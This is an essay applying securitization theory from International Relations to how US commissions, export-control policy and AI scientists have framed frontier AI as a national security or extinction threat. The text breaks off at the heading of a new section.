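# Securitization theory and the framing of frontier AI as a national security threat

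## How securitization theory explains the move to emergency politics

Securitization theory, from the field of International Relations, explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. The Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, developed it between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. They held that for an issue to become a security issue, someone with standing must present it as a threat to survival and others must accept that account; danger alone is not enough. Their acceptance opens the way to measures that ordinary politics would refuse. The whole process is called securitization.

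Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, uses road deaths and terrorism to show that the issues treated as security threats are not always the most dangerous ones. Many more people die each year on the roads than in terrorist attacks. Most societies accept road deaths as normal, but since September 2001 governments have called terrorism a leading threat and used it to justify surveillance, wars and the suspension of rights.

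Scholars have applied the theory mostly to migration, religion (especially Islam), the environment and epidemics. It is much more popular in Europe than in the United States. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, counted over seventy articles on it since 1995 in the European journal Security Dialogue and none in the American journal International Security. Scholars have only recently applied it to artificial intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined twenty-five statements on AI by US government bodies, technical organisations and news media, and found that nearly all of them treated the technology as a security matter of some kind. The gravest such warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

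### "Security" as something people do with words

Securitization theory starts from an objection to how scholars used the word "security". In the 1980s some scholars wanted to keep the study of security to armies and war, and others wanted to add poverty, pollution and migration. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), argued that the reformers still shared the traditionalists' beliefs that security exists in the world before anybody talks about it and that more of it is always better. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, had tied security to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver replied that this definition makes anything that can hurt a person a potential security problem, so the word no longer distinguishes security problems from other problems.

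To explain what sets security apart, Wæver borrowed from the philosopher John L. Austin. Austin had noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them, such as saying "I do" at a wedding, naming a ship, or leaving a watch to a brother in a will. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can fail, for example if one of the couple is already married. As Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Austin called the requirements for them to succeed felicity conditions. Austin also separated three layers of any such "speech act": what the words say, what the speaker does in saying them (warn, promise, order), and what effect they have on the people who hear them. Much of the later debate over securitization is about which of these layers matters.

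Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is an act in itself, like making a wedding vow. When a representative of the state does so, "the utterance itself is the act." It moves the matter into a special category and claims for the state a right to use whatever means will stop it. This also changes the position of everyone else. Wæver compared a group pressing for unwanted change to a player whose opponent may rewrite the rules mid-game.

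Wæver traces the force of the word "security" to war. A state that loses a war may lose the power to decide anything else, so while the war lasts it takes priority over schools and pensions. The fighting also follows its own logic, which the Prussian theorist Clausewitz described as a push toward extremes. Wæver thought that speakers could apply this structure to non-military issues. A currency crisis or a flow of refugees can take the place of war in the argument if someone can present it as deciding whether the state continues to govern itself. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction to the subject, describes the message as roughly that unless we deal with this, nothing else will matter.

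Securitization theory cannot determine whether a danger is real. According to Stritzel, scholars stop asking whether a claim of threat is true and ask what effects it has. A false claim can still succeed. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, opens with George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although Iraq had no such stock. A real danger can also go for decades without anyone treating it as an emergency. Calling an issue securitized describes how people handle it. Whether they are right to handle it that way is a matter for engineers, epidemiologists or intelligence analysts.

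### From ordinary issue to emergency

In 1998, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which remains the standard text of the Copenhagen School.

The model begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that declares something to be under existential threat. In his 1995 chapter, Wæver considered only state elites. The book extended the role to political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups, but it also states that only a minority of people hold positions in which others generally accept them as voices of security.

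The referent object is what the actor describes as threatened and as having a legitimate claim to survive. In military affairs it is usually the state. Critical Legal Thinking lists examples from other areas: sovereignty or a form of government in politics, a whole economy or one industry, a nation or a religious community, the climate or a single local species. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization when the referent object is larger than any state, especially when it is humanity.

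The actor then has to present the threat as existential. Stritzel, following Wæver, identifies three features of such speech: survival is at stake, the matter takes priority over others, and time is short. The choice of a name can convey much of the threat. E-International Relations cites the migrant camp at Calais that people called "the Jungle", a word that portrays the place as lawless and dangerous before anyone has made an argument.

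The steps so far are only a securitizing move, or an attempt at securitization. The attempt succeeds only if the audience, the people whose agreement the actor needs, accepts it. The audience may be the public, legislators, officials or a small circle of generals.

If the audience agrees, the actor can take extraordinary measures. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had in mind using force and taking special powers. The term is easy to stretch, so it is best reserved for actions that break the rules normally binding a government, such as seizure, secrecy, or compulsion without the usual procedure. A bigger budget or a new office under an existing statute does not qualify, even if the speech announcing it was alarming.

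The book also places every issue on a range. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not argue about. A politicized issue is part of public policy. It requires government decisions and money, and people contest it under the normal rules. A securitized issue is handled outside those rules. For example, at first only doctors may discuss an infectious disease. Later a parliament argues over the vaccine budget, and then a government closes schools and orders people to stay at home. Issues can move along this range in both directions, so any description of an issue's position applies only to a given date.

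The book lists three facilitating conditions that make a move likely to succeed. Stritzel quotes them in full and traces them to Austin's felicity conditions.

- The form of the statement. It has to follow the grammar of security: a threat to survival and an urgent demand.
- The speaker's authority, or more exactly the relation between speaker and audience, which affects how likely the audience is to accept the claim.
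- The features of the alleged threat, which may help or hinder. A column of tanks at a border is easier to present as a mortal danger than a slow change in rainfall.

Wæver's chapter helps to explain why tanks are easier to securitize than environmental damage. The field of security developed around conflicts in which one side tries to impose its will on the other. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, so a speaker who wants to securitize it has no enemy to point to. Wæver added that this makes such damage no less serious. He also mentioned that the speaker must have the means to act, which the three conditions leave out. For example, a government without an army makes a poor speech act when it declares an invasion intolerable.

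### Does the utterance do the work, or the audience's agreement?

Securitization theory is inconsistent about whether an audience must accept a security claim. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one. By 1998 an issue was securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A president's declaration is therefore enough to securitize an issue on the earlier account but not on the later one. Stritzel found both ideas on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes securitization as a process of building a shared understanding and, a few lines later, as an utterance that is itself the act. He concluded that the theory has two centres of gravity and that rewording cannot fully merge them.

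Scholars who emphasize the utterance draw on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, for whom a speech act can create authority that the speaker did not have beforehand. Wæver liked this view because it allowed for words to establish a meaning that nobody could have inferred from the context. Vuori, who sides with Wæver, adds the moral argument that this approach keeps responsibility with the people who choose to speak of security. Attributing securitization entirely to the audience and the setting makes it harder to hold the speaker to account.

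Stritzel took the opposite view. He argued that security talk gets its force from the surrounding discourse and from positions of power that exist before anyone speaks, and that a theory of it therefore has to start with them.

Wæver himself supplied the best historical test. For decades, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had treated many kinds of contact with the West as threats to the survival of the system, and the label had worked, ultimately because Soviet tanks backed it. In 1989 it stopped working. Wæver called this a speech act failure and traced it to the inner circle. The regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy, but now the elites had also stopped believing in themselves. The same words from the same offices lost their effect once the listeners changed, which seems to be good evidence for the audience side. But the audience that mattered was a few hundred officials,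 not the public. And on Wæver's account, nobody at the end wanted to call the others to order, so it is unclear whether anyone even performed the act that failed. It may be fairer to say 1989 shows that speaker and audience depend on each other, which both camps could accept.

Even sympathetic scholars have complained that the Copenhagen School hardly said who the audience is. In their review, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that Michael Williams found the concept of audience "radically underdeveloped", and that Wæver conceded it needed a better definition and probably some differentiation. Mark Salter proposed separate popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of what makes a claim convincing. A warning that satisfies specialists may fail to persuade television viewers, and the reverse happens at least as often. To address the worry that audiences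 then multiply without end, Balzacq and his colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately empowers somebody to act.

The most useful distinction in this discussion, associated with Thierry Balzacq, is between an audience's moral and formal support. Moral support is agreement that the threat is real and serious. Formal support is a mandate from a body with the legal power to grant one, such as a vote in the legislature. Paul Roe tested the distinction on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but won the vote in Parliament, which in that case was enough for Britain to go to war. A government with the public's moral support but no formal support gains no new powers.

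The theory assumes that audiences are free to reject a securitizing claim. Stritzel asks what happens to the model when the securitizing actor is a dictator, whose listeners may accept a claim only because refusing is dangerous. Lene Hansen raises a related problem about people who cannot voice their insecurity. A woman at risk of an honour killing may increase the danger by naming it, so her insecurity never appears as a securitizing move, and a scholar who studies only speeches will miss it.

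### Security made by routine

The Paris School, a loose group of researchers around the political sociologist Didier Bigo, raises a different objection. Its members studied police forces, border agencies and the people who run databases, and saw them producing security in their daily work, without dramatic speeches or declared exceptions.

The best-known example is European migration policy. Bigo argued in the 1990s that EU institutions were assessing immigration as a security threat and acting accordingly. Baele and Thomson describe the kinds of practices scholars now study, such as building border fences, linking security databases with others built for different purposes, creating settings where professionals meet, and founding specialist institutions. These practices put security measures in place directly. They also lead the public to see migrants as a threat, without anyone arguing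 the point.

If the Paris School is right, someone who reads only presidential addresses will date the change too late and credit it to the wrong people. The change may have come years earlier, through a form, a watch list or a purchasing rule. The Paris School's view also weakens the Copenhagen model's distinction between normal and exceptional politics, since a measure that officials repeat every day is hardly an exception. But a theory that counts every fence and form as securitization risks explaining nothing in particular, and Baele and Thomson report the worry that the concept has become a catch-all. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka warn against taking the labels too seriously, since few scholars fit neatly into one school. They see the Paris School as a separate approach whose concepts overlap with those of securitization theory, not as a branch of it.

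### When has a securitizing move succeeded?

There are three candidates for the finishing line, and scholars have not agreed on one.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde consider an issue securitized when an audience accepts the argument that it is a threat. The argument has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible to justify, but no one has to take the measures. Resonance is hard to observe, and it is unclear whether a poll or a run of editorials would show it. In later work Wæver proposed a slightly firmer test, which is whether the audience tolerates the government breaking rules it would otherwise have been expected to obey. But tolerance is also hard to observe, because it is often just silence.

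Authorization is easier to observe than agreement because a vote or a signed order has a date. Using authorization to mark the move to emergency politics means requiring formal support, but the usefulness of that test depends on the constitution. Where a ruler needs nobody's permission, authorization comes with the speech that declares the threat, so it is little evidence that anyone agreed.

Other scholars judge securitization successful only once the government has acted. Nicole Jackson, writing on the trafficking of people and drugs in post-Soviet Central Asia, proposed a change in policy as the indicator. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how large a change must be to count. Policies also change for other reasons, so a new policy after a frightening speech does not prove that the speech caused it.

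The choice of criterion can change whether a case counts as a success. Britain in 2003 fails on acceptance if the audience is the public, but passes on authorization and execution. The many legislatures that have declared a climate emergency show the opposite pattern, since they accepted the language but mostly suspended no rules afterwards. It is therefore sensible to report acceptance, authorization and execution separately instead of using the single word "success".

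### Threats and risks

Many speakers who link an issue to security describe possible harms and call for precautions, without naming an enemy or asking for emergency powers. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, when they asked whether governments had securitized their preparations for a changing climate. The 2024 study's framework, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted to AI, sorts statements into three kinds.

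| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker describes the problem | Direct harm that endangers the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm later | Something that officials can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker calls for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goals |
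| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

Threat-based framing is what the Copenhagen School meant by a securitizing move. Risk-based framing fits the original theory poorly because it involves neither an existential threat nor a request to break the rules, and a strict reader of the 1998 book would not call it securitization at all. It is still useful as a separate category because it leads to different policies. Governments tend to respond to a named adversary with weapons and secrecy, and to a diffuse hazard with inspections, reporting duties and standards, which regulators can run for decades.

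Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI as an example of risk-based framing. In their coding of the text, "risk" accounted for about 42% and "regulation" for about 20%. They still placed the order outside normal politics, because it treated AI differently from comparable hazards and named national security as something at stake. That is a judgement call, and another reader might have put the order in the last column. Counts of this kind also measure only a speaker's vocabulary, not whether any audience took in the message.

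### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver, the theory's founder, wanted less security, though most people think of security as a good thing. He used the slogan "less security, more politics!" for desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics.

Wæver defines security as a situation in which people face a security problem and have taken some measure against it, and insecurity as one in which they face the same problem and have taken none. Both keep everyone thinking about threats and defences, so the slogan does not ask for insecurity. Wæver preferred a condition in which the subject of security does not come up, as is the case between Denmark and Sweden, for example.

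One of his reasons was that those in power decide what counts as a security problem, so they can use the label to take control of an issue and shut out their critics. In a 2000 article with Carsten Bagge Laustsen, quoted by Baele and Thomson, he named this damage to democracy along with a tendency toward conflict and escalation. Escalation comes partly from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the purpose is defence or attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Treating a problem as a security issue also tends to put the wrong people in charge of it. In his work on HIV/AIDS, Stefan Elbe observed that security language can raise money and attention for a disease while shifting the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties.

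Wæver took his model from the Cold War. Under Willy Brandt, West Germany tried to stabilise the existing order in Europe as a way of overcoming it. Because Eastern governments then had less to fear, they had fewer excuses for treating every visitor and newspaper as subversive, and some matters returned to negotiation. Wæver argued that this policy softened the regimes before the revolutions of 1989, but he did not claim that it caused those revolutions.

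There are good objections to Wæver's preference for ordinary politics over securitization. Some climate scholars argue that ordinary politics has failed and that only emergency treatment will bring the necessary resources. Roe thinks critics have exaggerated the harm securitization does, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when it is morally right. Wæver himself qualified his preference with "other things being equal", which allows for exceptions. The model also does not depend on the preference. A person can use the model to trace how a government won emergency powers and still conclude that the government was right to ask for them.

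### The method applied: Ebola in 2014

Baele and Olivier Sterck called methods the Achilles' heel of securitization studies because authors seldom explain how they chose the speeches they analyse. Asking the same questions about every case is a partial remedy.

On 16 September 2014 Barack Obama spoke about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. As president, he had the highest authority. During the speech he widened what he wanted to protect from the stability of the region to "global security" and then to "all of us", including people who would never catch the disease. He treated the virus as only part of the threat and dwelt on the broken states, broken economies and panic that might follow. The immediate audience was the American public. As for the request, Obama said he had told his staff two months earlier to make Ebola a national security priority, and he announced a military command centre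 in Liberia under Major General Darryl Williams, who had already landed.

Baele and Thomson call Obama's 2014 speech a clear case of securitization with extraordinary measures. The language fits that description, but it is doubtful that the measures were extraordinary. Obama was reporting decisions already in motion and asked listeners for little beyond approval. Soldiers who run logistics for a relief effort break no rule that normally binds a government, and Obama compared the operation to the American response after the earthquake in Haiti. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war" with Covid-19, other leaders said much the same, and governments imposed curfews and lockdowns that would have been unthinkable a month before. Critics demanded more scrutiny by parliaments, and Sweden largely avoided the language of war. Emergency language accompanied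 a fairly ordinary deployment in 2014 and a real suspension of the rules in 2020, so telling such cases apart requires looking separately at what the speaker asked for and what the government then did.

The same six questions fit any case:

1. Who speaks, and from what position?
2. What does the speaker want to protect?
3. From what, or from whom?
4. Before which audience, and does that audience have legal power or only an opinion?
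5. What does the speaker ask for?
6. What does the audience grant, and what does the government then do with it?

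## Two commissions of the US Congress: the AI commission of 2019–2021 and the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

Two bodies that Congress set up to advise it have described AI as a contest with China that the United States could lose. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) worked from 2019 to 2021, and the government adopted a good part of its advice. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a permanent body, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The new programme would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Congress does not appear to have voted on that proposal. Neither commission could order anything, so both depended on lawmakers and officials to act on their advice.

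### An audience that chose its speakers

Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018 through the annual defence authorization act and told it to work out how the government should advance AI for the country's security and defence. Members of Congress picked twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the secretary of defense picked two and the secretary of commerce one.

Several commissioners worked for companies that could sell AI services to the government. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google for a decade. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among those four companies. This does not prove that the commissioners wrote to promote sales, and few people outside such companies knew the technology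 as well. But a commission with these members was unlikely to advise the government to buy less AI. The vice chair, Robert Work, had worked for the government as deputy secretary of defense.

In the NSCAI's *Final Report* (March 2021), the executive director thanked government agencies for lending civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides for working closely with the commission. The Copenhagen model treats the speaker and the audience as separate parties. Here the audience was Congress, which had ordered the report, appointed most of the commissioners and helped them with their work. Its later agreement is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than a vote by sceptics would be.

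The commissioners delivered what they called an uncomfortable message, that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted to protect the American lead in technology because they thought the country's wealth and military power depended on it. They named China as the rival that could take that lead within a decade, and asked that the armed forces be ready for AI by 2025.

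### Counting the language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how far the NSCAI's language differed from the White House's. They drew a list of codes from securitization theory, labels such as "threat" or "regulation" that a reader attaches to passages, and added more after a first round of reading, for a total of thirty. They then used the program Atlas.ti to count how often each code occurred in their twenty-five texts and which codes occurred together.

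Across all the texts, "security" was coded most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135). "Militarization" was coded 575 times, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255. "Security" occurred alongside "risk" 145 times and alongside "threat" 90 times.

"Militarization" accounted for 10.67% of the codings in the NSCAI text and 1.60% in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, while "regulation" accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The NSCAI text also contained 696 references to China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that the commission used the language of threats, while the order did not.

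They offered two explanations. The first is institutional, that bodies with a defence mandate look for adversaries and departments that run regulatory programmes look for things to regulate. The second is political, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They treated the political explanation as unproven, partly because one of Trump's orders, on the use of AI in federal agencies, leaned toward the risk-based framing.

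It is unclear which NSCAI report they coded. Their text dates it to 2019, and their reference list names the interim report of November 2019. But 696 references to China is a lot for an interim report of about a hundred pages, and would fit more easily in the final report of 2021, which has more than 700 pages. If the reference list is right, the percentages describe the commission's language sixteen months before its final recommendations.

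A bigger difficulty is that the codes may reflect a document's subject more than its attitude. The highest reported "militarization" score, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs lawmakers but does not recommend policies. A neutral briefing about military AI will mention the military often, and an executive order instructing regulators will mention regulation. The comparison with the NSCAI probably reflects a real difference in outlook, though I would not rely on the size of the difference.

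The corpus is also small, and the researchers chose texts that already discussed AI together with security or risk, so the figures do not measure how common such language is in government. The later actions of Congress and the executive are better evidence of whether anyone accepted the commission's message.

### What the government adopted

The AI commission asked mostly for money, government offices and trained people. It recommended a technology council in the White House, an academy to train digital specialists for the civil service, shared computing resources for university researchers, and enough investment in chips to stay two generations ahead of China.

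Congress granted some of this. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version of the shared computing resource in January 2024. The commission was not solely responsible for the chip subsidies, because a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 had given carmakers and their representatives in Congress their own reasons to want factories at home.

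Other requests stalled. The commission had proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. In May 2024, the Senate's AI Working Group was still urging Congress to reach that level "as soon as possible" in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Lawmakers had accepted the commission's warning but kept control of the budget, as they do in ordinary politics.

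### Chip export controls

The NSCAI had also advised the government to coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the machines that make the most advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods, went further by requiring licences to export the machines and the fastest AI chips to China and limiting how Americans could help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

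The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon began selling versions with slower connections in China. The bureau rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 to cover those versions, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped them in May.

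After that the policy loosened. In April 2025 Trump's officials stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but in July they agreed to allow them again. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) observed that chip bans had become "bargaining chips" in wider trade negotiations. The government's willingness to negotiate over the bans suggests it did not believe its survival depended on them.

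Throughout this period, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still pay for time on one in someone else's data centre. The export rules often did not apply because no chip crossed a border. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, gives the example of iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019 and that was renting Nvidia's A100 chips. The commission found no comprehensive legal power to restrict cloud services the way the government restricts exports.

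In November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed remote access by regulating the chips themselves. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A year earlier, the USCC had proposed nearly the opposite. It wanted to replace sales of many advanced chips with supervised renting, because a provider can cut off a customer but cannot recall a chip once sold.

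Enforcement of the chip controls has been uneven. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a December commentary, estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

The case for calling these controls ordinary trade law is strong. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the same defence act that created the NSCAI. The United States also restricted technology sales to communist countries throughout the Cold War. The bureau publishes its thresholds, and companies can design products that stay below them or apply for licences.

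But the 2018 act gives officials unusual freedom. It exempts export controls from the normal duty to consult the public before making a rule, and from most court review under general administrative law. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. On a strict definition this is not an extraordinary measure, because Congress had loosened the rules in advance and the officials broke none that bound them. The exception has become office routine, as the Paris School would expect.

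The revenue-sharing deal of August 2025 is the best candidate for rule-breaking, since the 2018 act forbids charging fees for export licence applications. But the deal let more chips reach China. In securitization theory, governments break rules to stop a threat, so the deal fits the theory badly.

### "A Manhattan Project-like program"

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. Its twelve commissioners sent their *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November 2024. They asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

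The commission's detailed proposals were more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests, with its associations of secrecy, wartime urgency and a single state laboratory. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority grades under rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before its other orders. Officials have kept the grade for a small number of programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

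Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the design to the executive branch. The commission also gave no specific investment strategy, Tong reported in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

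Contracts and priority ratings are existing tools, so the request was not for emergency powers, though it could have led to them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. A president who directed most advanced chips to one project could in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models without nationalizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the act could be used this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

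### The evidence for a race

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report offers little support for this and hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation. Its chapter on technology describes Chinese subsidies, data centres and a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can want to lead an industry without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

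The USCC was fairly reassuring about the state of the competition. It judged the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and a statement by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI developers were two years behind their American peers. It thought China was unlikely to catch up in producing high-end AI chips at scale with current technology. It also suggested that censorship might hold Chinese models back, since developers had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that a model gave "safe" answers.

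The argument for urgency rested instead on first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever gets a decisive technology first may keep the lead permanently. On that view, even a country with a comfortable lead should hurry. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. A year later, the USCC applied the same reasoning to quantum computing, saying it "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking machines and is probably hiding its most advanced work.

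Such an argument is very hard to refute, because missing evidence can count as a sign of concealment. But it is not foolish, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before the CIA expected it. Critics of the commission preferred another Cold War precedent, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Neither precedent is much evidence of what China was doing in 2024.

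Critics also found signs of haste. The chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. It defines AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are different goals, and anyone running a crash programme would need to know which one to pursue. The recommendation does not address how to keep such a system under control. When Axios raised the danger, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

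*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the fullest case against racing. It argues that the United States might lose. The race might also start a war, because neither side can count AI capabilities the way it counts missiles, and each may fear that the other is about to pull ahead. Or humanity might lose control of the systems, since developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that an American race to build it could change that.

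Two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, called the timing helpful for an administration that was considering tighter export controls. R1 showed that the commission had been right to expect surprises, and that Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than its own chapter suggested. But R1 did not establish the claim that China was racing to AGI, because it was evidence of ability rather than intention.

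### What became of the proposal

Congress showed little interest. Four weeks after the commission reported, a House task force of twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans published its own plan for AI. The task force favoured regulation sector by sector, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials, while Congress was busy with the budget.

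In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to build an AI platform for scientific research. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it did not adopt the commission's goal of building AGI or put the AI companies under government direction. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2024) quoted experts who thought the commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive.

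The commission itself stopped pressing for an AGI programme, at least in public. None of the ten key recommendations in its 2025 report openly repeats the call. One of the ten, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AGI. Lawmakers with access to the annex can still debate that recommendation, but the public cannot.

In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission, Luong (2026) argued that China was betting on cheap, openly available models and wide adoption rather than on a single breakthrough. Factories and robots that use these models produce data, which developers use to improve the models. Export controls on chips do little to interrupt that cycle. Luong left open whether China had chosen this strategy or had adopted it because it lacked chips, but in either case a crash programme to reach AGI first would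 not counter it.

The commission's priorities moved in the same direction. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), in which the Shanghai news site 观察者网 retold a Reuters report. The next annual report came out on 18 November with thirty recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as its main themes. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers topics including "turning data into assets and ammunition" and the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on.

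## Scientists who warn of extinction: humanity as the thing to be protected

The two congressional commissions wanted to protect an American lead over China. Many leading AI scientists instead see humanity as at risk and the technology itself as the source of the danger. Like the company staff who resigned with public warnings in 2026, these scientists have the authority of experts but cannot order anyone to act. Their audience is also harder to identify than Congress, since no legislature or court acts for humanity as a whole.

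### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and professors at Chinese universities.

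The statement only partly fits the Copenhagen School's model of a securitizing move. Extinction is the gravest threat to survival, although the signatories left readers to infer that they meant human extinction. They did not claim that time was short. They asked for the risk to be a priority alongside other dangers, whereas a securitizing actor normally asks for its issue to come before all others. They did not name an enemy, say which government should act or propose any measures. "Mitigating" and "risk" are words from insurance and public health, so the statement combines the stakes of threat-based framing with the vocabulary of risk-based framing.

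The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views people can hold in public without seeming extreme. They were asking people to allow discussion of the threat, which is a smaller request than asking them to agree that it is real.

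Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading company paused. In May all five signed the sentence on extinction, which committed them to nothing. That sentence was compatible both with wanting to ban the technology and with thinking that a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

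For the same reason, governments could do little with the statement. The signatories asked for moral support but proposed no measures to authorize, so even a legislator who fully agreed with them had no bill to vote for.

### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

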